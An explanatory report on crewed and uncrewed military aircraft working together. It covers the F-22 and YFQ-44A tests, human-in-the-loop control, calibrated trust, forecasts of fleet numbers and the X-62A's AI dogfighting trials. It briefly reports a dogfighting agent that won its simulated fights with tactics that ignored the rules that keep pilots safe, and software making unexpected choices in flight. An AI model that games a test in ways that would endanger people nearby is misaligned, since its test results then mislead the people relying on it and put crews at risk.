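# Can military AI agents be trusted while crewed and uncrewed systems operate side by side for decades?

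## What it means for crewed and uncrewed forces to operate side by side

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, people aboard one aircraft, ship or vehicle direct, or work beside, others with nobody aboard. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat American stealth fighter, gave broad tactical orders to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril. The jet's onboard software turned the orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, as Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The YFQ-44A belongs to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing semi-autonomous jets to fly with crewed fighters. Australia, China, Britain and several other countries are working on aircraft for the same role.

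Many military planners expect crewed and uncrewed platforms to operate together for decades, with software helping human operators at first and gradually taking over roles. Whether people can trust that software depends a good deal on which decisions they give it. A pilot who lets software hold formation takes a different risk from one who lets it select targets, though people use the word "drone" for both.

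### Four ways of dividing the work

In remote piloting, a person on the ground or in another aircraft steers the uncrewed aircraft through a radio or satellite link and decides where to go and what to attack. Software may keep the aircraft stable, but it makes no tactical choices. The link is the weak point because if it fails (a "lost link"), the pilot can no longer steer, and the aircraft has to fall back on whatever its designers built in.

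In pre-programmed automation, people set the route and actions before take-off, and the machine carries them out. The YFQ-44A's first flight, in October 2025, was close to this. Army Recognition reported that the jet followed a preplanned mission profile from taxi to landing and managed its own flight controls and throttle. Such automation can still leave the machine to choose which specific target to attack. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s, and people chose only the kind of target in advance. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definition, so a machine's age and simplicity are poor guides to how much people have delegated to it.

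The October 2026 flight demonstrated supervised mission autonomy. Mission autonomy is software that turns a tactical order into manoeuvres and tasks, and it is distinct from the flight controls that keep the aircraft in the air. In a February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet from General Atomics, to move to waypoints, fly combat patrols and take on simulated threats, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). An order to patrol an area doesn't specify the exact path, the speed, when to turn or where to point the sensors. The software fills in those details while the pilot flies the fighter.

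An AI agent is software that pursues an assigned goal by choosing its own sequence of actions. Mission autonomy fits that description narrowly, but agents that plan or advise need not fly anything. They produce a proposed course of action, a ranked list of targets or a set of orders for other units. Scale AI, a contractor, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security points out that it is unclear where such software falls under Pentagon definitions, because the Pentagon wrote them with weapons in mind. An advising agent can shape an attack long before anyone aims a weapon, by determining which options the commander sees.

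| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Who chooses the route | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The remote pilot or crew | The remote pilot, moment by moment | The remote pilot, while the link works |
| Pre-programmed automation | People, before launch; for a weapon like Harpy they choose a class of target and the machine picks the individual one | Mission planners, before launch | An operator, if the design includes a recall or abort command and the link works; otherwise nobody |
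| Supervised mission autonomy | The pilot or another operator, under present CCA policy | The software, within limits that the pilot sets | The supervising pilot or operator, while the link works |
| AI agent that plans or advises | The commander, often from options that the agent has put forward | The agent proposes and the commander approves | The commander, before the orders go out; after that, whoever controls the platforms carrying them out |

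The same machine can be used in several of these ways. The YFQ-44A, for example, went from flying a preplanned profile to taking live tactical orders within about a year.

### In the loop, on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve an action before the machine takes it, and "on the loop" when the machine proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. The two differ in practice when the person doesn't respond, perhaps because jamming has cut off the pilot supervising an uncrewed jet or because that pilot is busy evading a missile. The jet then holds its fire if the pilot is in the loop, but goes ahead if the pilot is on the loop.

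Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often assume that it does, as Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible.

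The CCA programme has a tighter rule, under which only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. The U.S. Air Force stated this rule in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, after a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The same announcement quotes a general who said that the jet can run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible, since a pilot can authorise a shot and leave the steps to software. But how much the pilot decides depends on how narrow the parameters are. Approving an attack on one aircraft that the pilot has identified leaves less to the software than approving attacks on anything hostile inside a block of airspace.

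A single mission can therefore mix the two kinds of control. Anduril said an operator would be "on the loop" but not in it for all the YFQ-44A's taxi and flight tests, Shephard Media reported in *Anduril's YFQ-44A successfully completes first flight test*. Under the weapons rule, the same jet has a person in the loop for its missiles.

Control can also shift during a mission, so someone who was in the loop when choosing the target may be unable to control the weapon seconds later. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American drone that flies into its target, steered it for most of the flight and gave up control for the final dive. In Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

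Sometimes the rules for operating a system change while the system itself stays the same. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which is in-the-loop control. Just Security attributes this restriction to a combination of system design and operating procedure. A commander under pressure can change a procedure much faster than an engineer can change a design, so how a force runs a system in peacetime is weak evidence of how it will run it in war.

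### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers often treat trust as a relation with three parts: the one who trusts, the one trusted, and the action expected. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) applies this analysis to military AI. A question like "do pilots trust the YFQ-44A?" has no definite answer unless it specifies a task. US Air Force generals were already judging autonomy task by task in 2022. They rated automatic take-off and landing, routing and fuel planning as pretty good and treated formation-keeping as settled, but wanted people to keep making decisions about lethal force, according to The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*.

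Trustworthiness is how well a system does a stated task under stated conditions, whatever its users believe. Users can easily trust a system more or less than its performance warrants. A squadron that has never flown its jet under heavy jamming may have every confidence in it, even though it fails in those conditions. Another squadron may refuse to rely on software that does the job better than its own crews. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches the system's trustworthiness for the task. Too much reliance can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, while too little wastes the machine and shifts work back to people.

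Calibrating trust in a system requires measurements of its performance, and these may not be available. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, if no one monitors a system, its crew must rely on their own experience to notice when its performance declines.

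People also mean different things when they call something trustworthy. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire that the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built to separate these meanings. They began with 62 items and ended with 16, four for each of four qualities (HRI Scale Database, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, 2024). Reliable and capable make up performance trust, with items such as "predictable", "consistent", "skilled" and "competent". Sincere and ethical make up moral trust, with items such as "candid", "genuine" and "principled". Respondents report their own impressions, so a high score is evidence that they trust the robot but not that it works.

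The distinction between capability and reliability matters even before moral questions arise. A system is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if it does so repeatedly in varied conditions. One successful flight is evidence of capability. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the Air Force still has to examine, and these are relevant to reliability.

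Wood gives a military example in which performance trust and moral trust diverge. A targeting system that found enemy vehicles and guided weapons into them every time, but ignored whether civilians were nearby, would deserve high performance trust for hitting vehicles. However, the law of war forbids some of those strikes because the expected harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. A second system that holds back in such cases will hit fewer vehicles, so it will look less reliable on a test that counts only hits, even though the strikes it withholds are the reason to prefer it. Wood concludes that no single scale can rank the two systems. He adds that a peacekeeping force and an army fighting a peer enemy could reasonably judge the same drone differently, because they need different things from it.

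It is fair to ask whether a machine can be ethical or sincere, and Wood admits to some awkwardness on this point. For a jet, moral trust makes most sense as a judgment about people, specifically whether the designers built in restraint and whether the commanders who send it mean to respect the law. Sincerity applies more directly to an agent that explains its recommendations in words, since its stated reasons may not match how it reached them. Wood warns that a wrong or misleading explanation may damage trust more than no explanation.

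### Problems peculiar to a mixed force

A mixed force lacks an advantage that all-crewed forces have and another that all-uncrewed forces have. Members of an all-crewed force share training and can talk to one another. In an all-uncrewed force, a machine that mistakenly harms its own side destroys only equipment, though its mistakes can still harm civilians and enemy soldiers.

The most obvious difficulty is avoiding collisions in the same sky or sea. Derek Brannon, who directs the group that plans the Marine Corps' future aviation, said the service still had a lot to learn about "flying, and executing next to an F-35, and not hitting each other", The War Zone reported. A jet on a fixed route is fairly easy to avoid. Letting software choose the manoeuvres makes a jet more useful in a fight but harder to fly beside, because the human pilot cannot be sure which way it will turn. Ships have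 a similar problem when the other vessel has no bridge crew to hail by radio.

A machine's error can harm people on its own side through a mistaken attack as well as a collision. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Pentagon policy doesn't make clear whether the original approval lets the drones hunt for single tanks across the area. The question is more pressing in a mixed force, because the brigade's own crewed vehicles may have since driven into that area. If the swarm hits one, the result is fratricide and possibly a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

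Handovers also cause trouble. Control may pass from a ground operator to a fighter pilot, from the pilot to onboard software when the link drops, and back again when the link returns. Whoever takes over needs to know what the aircraft is doing, which orders it is following and what it is allowed to attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. It also requires that people be able to intervene when a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents. A fighter pilot has little attention to spare for that duty. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports at second hand that the pilot directed the drone from a tablet in the first F-22 trial with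 an MQ-20, in 2025, and that a General Atomics vice president has conceded that managing a tablet while flying a jet and working its weapons is very hard. The February 2026 test used a different interface.

Equipment of different ages also has to work together. The Air Force chose the F-22 as the first fighter to operate with CCAs, yet FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* explains that the F-35 is in some ways better suited. The F-22 is an older design with less advanced communications. It also flies under very strict limits on radio and sensor emissions, because emissions can reveal a stealth aircraft. Supervising the uncrewed jet can therefore increase the risk of detection, since every order or veto may require a transmission. An on-the-loop pilot who keeps radio silence to stay hidden is not supervising the uncrewed jet during that time.

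New software also creates a compatibility problem. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put mission autonomy software from two suppliers onto jets from two manufacturers, using a common government-owned standard. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) names the suppliers as Collins and Shield AI. The standard means the service does not have to depend on one company, and it should make mission software easier to change without changing the aircraft. Wood argues that trust in a machine often rests more on familiarity than on technical knowledge, much as a tank commander can feel that something is wrong with the vehicle before knowing what. A pilot who has learned how one version behaves may fly the next month beside an identical-looking jet that manoeuvres differently, and will need new test results before relying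 on it as much.

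## Expert forecasts and force plans: how long the mixed period may last

How many times a pilot will have to relearn how an uncrewed partner behaves depends on how long the two fly together. Forecasts of that period can differ without contradicting one another, because capability, equipment and authority change at different speeds and forecasters may be predicting different ones. Capability is what the software can do. Equipment changes as forces retire crewed platforms and buy uncrewed ones, and authority changes as governments and commanders let software decide more. An air force could own software that outflies its pilots and still take twenty years to retire the pilots' aircraft. It could also let the software choose targets while keeping every pilot.

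### Who expects a long mixed period

In December 2024 Brigadier General Doug Wickert told reporters that armed forces might one day rely completely on robots, but that this was "centuries away". Wickert commanded the US Air Force wing that tests AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to Defense One's *Robot reality check*, he based his view partly on the remaining gap between the digital world and real flight, and on the "unexpected" choices the software still made in the air. He also thought that war was too complicated to hand over lightly, and asked whether countries would fight more readily if no people were involved.

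None of this supports a figure in centuries. Engineers might fix the odd flight behaviour within a few years, while an ethical objection could last indefinitely or end with a change of government. Wickert was also talking about complete reliance on robots. A force with nine uncrewed jets for every crewed one would still not be completely reliant on them, so he could be right that it will take centuries even if most pilots lost their jobs within decades. He also spoke under political pressure. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, then advisers to the incoming president, had been mocking the military for buying crewed fighters, and Wickert's base was preparing to test the next crewed fighter.

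In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025), Brian Moscioni recommends that the United States foster crewed aviation "through the end of the century". Moscioni, who joined the US Navy as a pilot of the EA-18G, an electronic-attack jet, wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center. He cites errors and delays in AI systems, pilots' limited trust in them, and the American decision in 2025 to build the F-47, a new crewed fighter. He adds that China's two newest combat jets appear from photographs to have cockpits.

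These points make a good case for Moscioni's more cautious conclusion, that crewed aircraft shouldn't be written off now, but they don't explain why the end of the century is a better date than 2060. His argument from cost is also weaker than it looks. He treats the vast cost of a fighter programme as a sign of commitment, and says that the F-35 cost nearly $2 trillion to develop. That sum is close to what the US Government Accountability Office estimated in *F-35 Sustainment* (2024) for buying the jets and flying them until 2088. Most of it is future running costs, which a government can avoid by retiring the aircraft early.

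More recent statements from the Air Force are less confident about pilots. Christopher Niemi, its first chief modernization officer, told senators in May 2026 that robot fighters would eventually be better than crewed ones, Aerospace America reported. He gave no date, and he expected "some disappointments and nasty surprises" from the CCA programme along the way. That month, a member of Congress asked Air Force Secretary Troy Meink whether crewed and uncrewed systems together were the service's future, and he answered "Absolutely".

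General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, was still unsure in September 2026 what the second batch of CCAs should do. He asked whether they should attack ground targets, carry more sensors, cost much less or launch from another aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. He wanted experience with the first batch before deciding. The Air Force can't know when uncrewed jets will replace pilots if it hasn't yet decided what the next ones will do.

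### Fleet targets and the money behind them

Meink announced in September 2026 that the Air Force would have at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032, on the way to a fleet of about 1,000. According to AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*, he said they would take on many missions that crewed fighters now fly. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* explains that the 1,000 autonomous aircraft by 2032 in some headlines include 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, cheaper drones that the service wants as successors to the remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper.

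The target of 500 is recent and ambitious. Four months earlier, the Air Force was aiming for somewhat more than 150 CCAs by the end of its five-year spending plan, according to Military Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the ‘MVP’ of Epic Fury* (2026). The service estimates that each CCA will cost about $20 million before mission equipment, so 500 would cost at least $10 billion. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy them. At that rate, buying 500 would take ten years, so meeting the 2032 goal would require roughly doubling annual spending. Congress had not yet approved the fiscal 2027 request when Meink spoke. Factory capacity looks like a smaller obstacle, since one manufacturer, Anduril, says it aims to build 150 a year.

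Crewed fighters still get far more money than uncrewed aircraft. John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman, told Air Force leaders in May that their budget didn't match their enthusiasm for uncrewed aircraft. He cited $7.4 billion for the F-35 and $5 billion for the F-47, against $1.4 billion for CCAs. His CCA figure seems to cover only research. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) puts the request at $2.37 billion with purchases included, which is about a fifth of the amount he cited for the two crewed jets.

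Spending is a poor guide to aircraft numbers, though, because uncrewed jets are cheaper. At $20 million each, the 2027 request would buy up to about 50 CCAs, more than the 38 F-35As in the same budget. The existing stock of fighters keeps the force mostly crewed. Stassis (2026) reported in *Congress may alter Air Force fighter structure* that the Air Force is below the minimum of 1,145 fighters it is supposed to keep. If it had roughly 1,145 fighters in 2032, 500 CCAs would make up about 30% of the combined fleet, and 1,000 would make up about 47%.

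The US Navy aims for a higher share but has set no deadline. In March 2021 an admiral told Congress that uncrewed aircraft might reach 40% of a carrier's air wing, the aircraft it takes to sea. By the following year officials were talking of 60%, according to Popular Science's *The Navy’s robot pilots could one day outnumber its human ones*. The higher figure reflected the wishes of Admiral Michael Gilday, the Navy's chief at the time. Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle, who directed air warfare, said that Gilday's "desire" gave him guidance for planning the future force, according to The War Zone's *Navy Carrier Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled*.

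Reaching 60% uncrewed aircraft would greatly change a carrier's air wing. Loiselle said in 2023 that a wing would no longer have 44 strike fighters on deck, FlightGlobal reported. If a wing kept about 70 aircraft, 28 would have crews, and some of those would be helicopters and radar planes.

The Navy is a long way from that. *Navy Wants 1,000 Mile Combat Radius For Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Navy was still asking companies for ideas, and that it remained unclear when armed uncrewed jets would reach its carriers. William Toti, performing the duties of Navy under secretary, later told the Senate that the programmes were "still nascent", according to RedState. *US Navy may pair CCA drones with F-35C fighters* (UA.News) reported that he thought CCAs could join the F-35C before the Navy's next crewed fighter arrived.

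Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended a "20-40-40" mix for the army, in which crewed platforms make up 20% and control the rest. Another 40% would be reusable systems such as drones, and the last 40% would be consumables: shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones. Because the total includes ammunition, the crewed share looks smaller than it would in a count of vehicles alone. Crews also have a permanent role in this design because they direct everything else. The Review set no date for moving beyond this mix.

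### Working out the overlap

The planned life of crewed aircraft gives a rough measure of how long they will operate alongside uncrewed ones. The F-35 is the clearest case because the Pentagon has published an end date, which it has moved from 2077 to 2088. No retirement date is public for the F-47 or the F/A-XX, the Navy's next carrier fighter. The F-22, used here for comparison, entered service in 2005, and the Air Force wants the F-47 to replace it, probably in the 2030s. The table therefore assumes that both new fighters enter service around 2033 and last 30 years.

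| Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed partner | Dates used | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US F-35 | Air Force CCA | 2032 (500 CCAs) to 2088 | 56 years |
| British F-35 | StormShroud, a jamming drone | 2025 to 2069 | 44 years |
| F-47 | Air Force CCA | 2033 to 2063 (assumed) | About 30 years |
| F/A-XX | Navy CCA | 2033 to 2063 (assumed); no date for the CCA | Up to 30 years |

Gilday's 2022 plan also suggests a long mixed period. He called for about 1,300 carrier-based combat aircraft by 2045, including F-35s, the F/A-XX and CCAs, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Wants Its Carrier Air Wing 60% Uncrewed*. The Navy now expects its first carrier drone, the MQ-25 tanker, to be operational in 2027. If both dates hold, its carriers would have a mixed force for at least 18 years.

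Uncrewed aircraft will change much faster than the crewed aircraft they fly with. General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, said in June 2024 that he didn't want collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) that lasted 25 to 30 years, because an aircraft built to last that long would have to do everything and cost too much. He expected a class of CCAs to be outdated after about a decade and ready for replacement or a heavy upgrade (Losey 2024, *No 30-year-old drone wingmen*). At that rate, the F-35 fleet could fly with five or six generations of CCA between 2032 and 2088, and its pilots would have to learn to work with each one.

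These dates are plans, and governments can retire aircraft early. Aircraft can also stay in service after they stop carrying crews. The X-62A began as an ordinary F-16 and now flies under software control with safety pilots aboard. Moscioni writes that the B-21, the Air Force's new bomber, can fly with or without people in it. An air force with aircraft like these could end the mixed period by flying them without crews. Retirement dates are therefore better evidence of how long the aircraft will fly than of how long they will have pilots.

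### Earlier forecasts of the last crewed fighter

People have predicted the end of the crewed fighter before. In April 1957 Duncan Sandys, Britain's defence minister, predicted in a white paper that guided missiles would eventually replace fighters. The government stopped work on fighters more advanced than the English Electric P.1, then a prototype. The P.1 became the Lightning, which the Royal Air Force flew until 1988. Britain is now developing another crewed fighter with Italy and Japan, and hopes to have it in service in 2035.

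Sandys was partly right about what missiles could do. Submarine-launched missiles took over Britain's nuclear deterrent from its bombers in 1969. But he mistakenly judged fighters mainly by one task, protecting the bomber bases from a Soviet attack. Fighters also inspect unidentified aircraft up close, escort other aircraft and fight in distant wars, none of which a missile on a launcher in England could do. Forecasters who compare AI and human pilots in a dogfight risk the same mistake, because dogfighting is also a small part of a fighter pilot's job.

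In 2015, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus said that the F-35 "should be, and almost certainly will be" the last crewed strike fighter the US Navy would buy or fly. In September 2026, the Pentagon chose Boeing to develop another crewed fighter, the F/A-XX, under a $20 billion contract. The jet is to replace the Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornets and EA-18Gs from the 2030s, according to Military Times' *US Navy selects Boeing to build next-generation F/A-XX fighter* (2026). Mabus's forecast will be wrong unless the government cancels the F/A-XX before buying any.

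AI had little to do with how that contract came about. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy opposed the F/A-XX because they doubted that American industry could build two new fighters at once. Congress funded it anyway, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Beats Northrop for Next Navy Jet Contract To Replace F-18* (2026). Mabus could therefore have been right about the progress of software even though his forecast failed.

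When Mabus spoke, the Navy's uncrewed X-47B jet had already taken off from a carrier and landed on one. It belonged to a programme meant to produce a long-range drone for surveillance and strike. In the mid-2010s the Navy turned that programme into one for a refuelling tanker, for reasons that Trevithick writes are still not entirely clear. The tanker, the MQ-25, was due in 2024 and is now three years late. More than a decade after the X-47B's landings proved that the technology worked, American carriers still have no operational strike drone.

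In 2009, the US Air Force was training more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots and had begun to speak of the end of the fighter pilot's era. Like Sandys and Mabus, it expected replacement too soon. These forecasts are a small sample, remembered because they failed, but they are still a reason to distrust anyone who names the last crewed fighter. Another Air Force document from 2009 has proved much more accurate. It described "loyal wingman" technology, in which uncrewed aircraft accompany crewed ones, well before the CCA programme existed. On this limited record, forecasters have done better at predicting that crewed and uncrewed aircraft would work together than that one would replace the other.

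### Reasons to expect a shorter period

AI could improve far faster than anything in that history. Two publications from 2026 show how widely informed people differ on this. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming such AI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

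Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put more weight on a measured trend in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that leading AI systems can complete half the time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold in a year. At that pace, AI systems would progress from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month in under three years. If the trend held and carried over to work outside the tests, very capable AI would arrive long before 2050.

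Neither publication forecasts military adoption. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the survey's definition leaves out physical occupations, which arguably include flying a fighter. Displacing pilots may not require general intelligence, since a narrow program that flies and fights well could do it while failing at most other professions. But even the survey's later date, 2050, is 38 years before the last American F-35 is due to retire. On either view, the F-35 is likely to operate alongside far more capable software than today's, and people will have to decide what role its pilot should have.

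War can also speed up procurement. Ukraine created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Air Force has lost at least 45 Reapers in the Middle East. In July it planned to have an initial 20 Massed Modular Aircraft ready in fiscal 2031, but by September it wanted 100 in 2029 and 500 by 2032. These are only targets, but a peacetime service rarely speeds up a schedule this much in two months.

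But neither war has yet displaced crewed fighters. The Massed Modular Aircraft will replace a drone rather than a crewed fighter. Ukraine, which has gone further with uncrewed weapons than almost any other country, signed letters of intent with Sweden and France in late 2025 for up to 250 crewed fighters. Aircraft delivered under those plans could fly into the 2060s. Wartime adoption has been fastest for small, cheap machines that a factory can redesign in weeks, so it may be a poor guide to how soon a jet that takes ten years to develop will be replaced.

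Competition with China could also shorten the mixed period. Niemi told senators it would be "a tragic shame" if American pilots faced robot fighters better than their own aircraft and the United States had no better answer. If one side's software fires without waiting for a person, the other side is at a disadvantage for every second its own software waits, so rivalry may put more pressure on how much authority software gets than on fleet size. For now, the visible evidence from China suggests mixed forces. Its new jets appear to have cockpits, and Moscioni cites a 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers on using language models to coordinate crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He also treats China's progress as a reason to hurry the crewed F-47, so the same rivalry can prolong crewed aviation.

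A shortage of pilots also gives an air force a reason to buy uncrewed aircraft, whether or not it trusts their software. Stassis lists the shortage, along with proposals to retire older aircraft, as background to Congress's review of the fighter fleet.

### What each forecast is about

Most of the forecasters have a stake in the answer. They may still be right, and the people who know most about AI pilots tend to be those whose careers depend on the technology. But it helps to know what each forecaster wants and which of the three rates of change they mean.

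| Forecaster and claim | Rate concerned | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wickert: robot-only war is centuries away | Capability and authority | Ran tests of both crewed and AI-flown jets; was answering critics of crewed fighters |
| Moscioni: keep crewed aircraft to 2100 | Equipment, with some capability | Joined the Navy to fly the EA-18G, which the F/A-XX will replace |
| Niemi: robot fighters will one day be better | Capability | Responsible for modernization, and needs Congress to support it |
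| Meink: 500 CCAs by 2032 | Equipment | Was asking Congress and industry for the resources |
| US Navy leaders: air wings 60% uncrewed | Equipment | Want carriers to stay useful against longer-range missiles |
| British reviewers: a 20-40-40 army | Equipment | Had to find more fighting power for a small army on a limited budget |
| Forecasting Research Institute: median dates of 2047 and 2050 | Capability | Its standing depends on accurate forecasts; some of its experts work in AI |
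| Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead: task length doubles in 4 to 4.5 months | Capability | Kokotajlo and Lifland are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress |

The equipment forecasts are the best supported, because they are based on contracts, production lines and retirement plans. They suggest that crewed and uncrewed aircraft will more likely than not operate together for several decades. The capability forecasts differ by decades. Authority is even harder to predict, and nobody in the table gives a date for it.

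Frank Kendall came closest to addressing how long the mixed period may last. As Air Force secretary until January 2025, he told the service to plan for about 1,000 CCAs, so he too has a reputation invested in uncrewed jets. In July 2026 he told a discussion in Washington that the military should "let the AI do it" once AI was better than a person at "deciding who to kill" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He gave no date for when AI would meet that condition, and his proposal conflicts with the CCA programme's present rule on releasing weapons.

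A government could drop that rule almost immediately, without changing its aircraft, or keep it for the whole life of the F-35. Kendall's condition would give it a basis for deciding, but only if someone had compared the software's decisions with a person's under conditions close to combat. Making that comparison would take much more testing than showing that a jet can follow an order and fire at a simulated target.

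## Flight tests and exercises with crewed aircraft

AI software first flew the X-62A in December 2022, almost three years before the YFQ-44A's first flight. The X-62A's best-known flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), ACE began with dogfights because human pilots also have to master close combat before attempting harder missions.

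### Training and flying the X-62A's agents

Developers trained many of the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the result and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, ran millions of simulated dogfights a day and matched its best agents against steadily stronger opponents. An agent then had to pass tests in a detailed simulation and on real aircraft hardware before it could fly. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says that to pass, an agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. These marks are much easier to reach against a weak agent than against a good pilot.

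Success in a simulator can also come from tactics that are too dangerous to use in the air. In August 2020 the winner of a DARPA contest between AI agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent's developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. A manoeuvre that ends in a harmless simulated collision could kill someone if an agent flew it beside a crewed jet.

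The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights in the first campaign on the real aircraft, in December 2022. Some agents practised dogfights and others fought at longer range, all against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions no major problems but reports "some differences" between the agents' results in flight and in simulation.

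A safety pilot sat in the jet throughout, and the jet also had automatic "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the trips disengage the experimental software, steady the jet and give control to the safety pilot. They work the same way whatever software is flying. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that he could therefore give the jet to "completely unproven robots" and still rate every flight as low risk. Shield AI says the limits for a dogfight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft.

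The trips also let AFRL's team fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. One change came after pilots complained that Shield AI's agent, which had already gone through the simulator, closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. Engineers added a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the company says later flights were safer and more precise.

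In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Air Force had still not said who won the dogfights by April 2024. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, had said in December 2023 that DARPA had briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Outsiders can't tell how much of that success came from how the test was structured without knowing the starting positions, the rules for each side and the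 number of fights.

The published evidence is therefore better on safety than on skill, and the safety evidence covers the agent only in combination with automatic trips and a pilot in the cockpit. The trips could disengage the AI without the pilot touching the switch, and Kohler does not report how many occurred. A CCA has no pilot on board, and Thomas (2024) describes the protections on an uncrewed test aircraft. Software clipped the agent's commands and shut it off at speed and altitude limits, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time, but only with a working link.

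Air Force Secretary Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI flew it, and accounts of the flight differ on whether the opponent was real. Copp's Associated Press report, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024), says the jet pursued a crewed aircraft. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* says the agents responded to a simulated threat. Both descriptions may be true of different parts of the flight, but the difference matters because only a real opponent poses a risk of collision.

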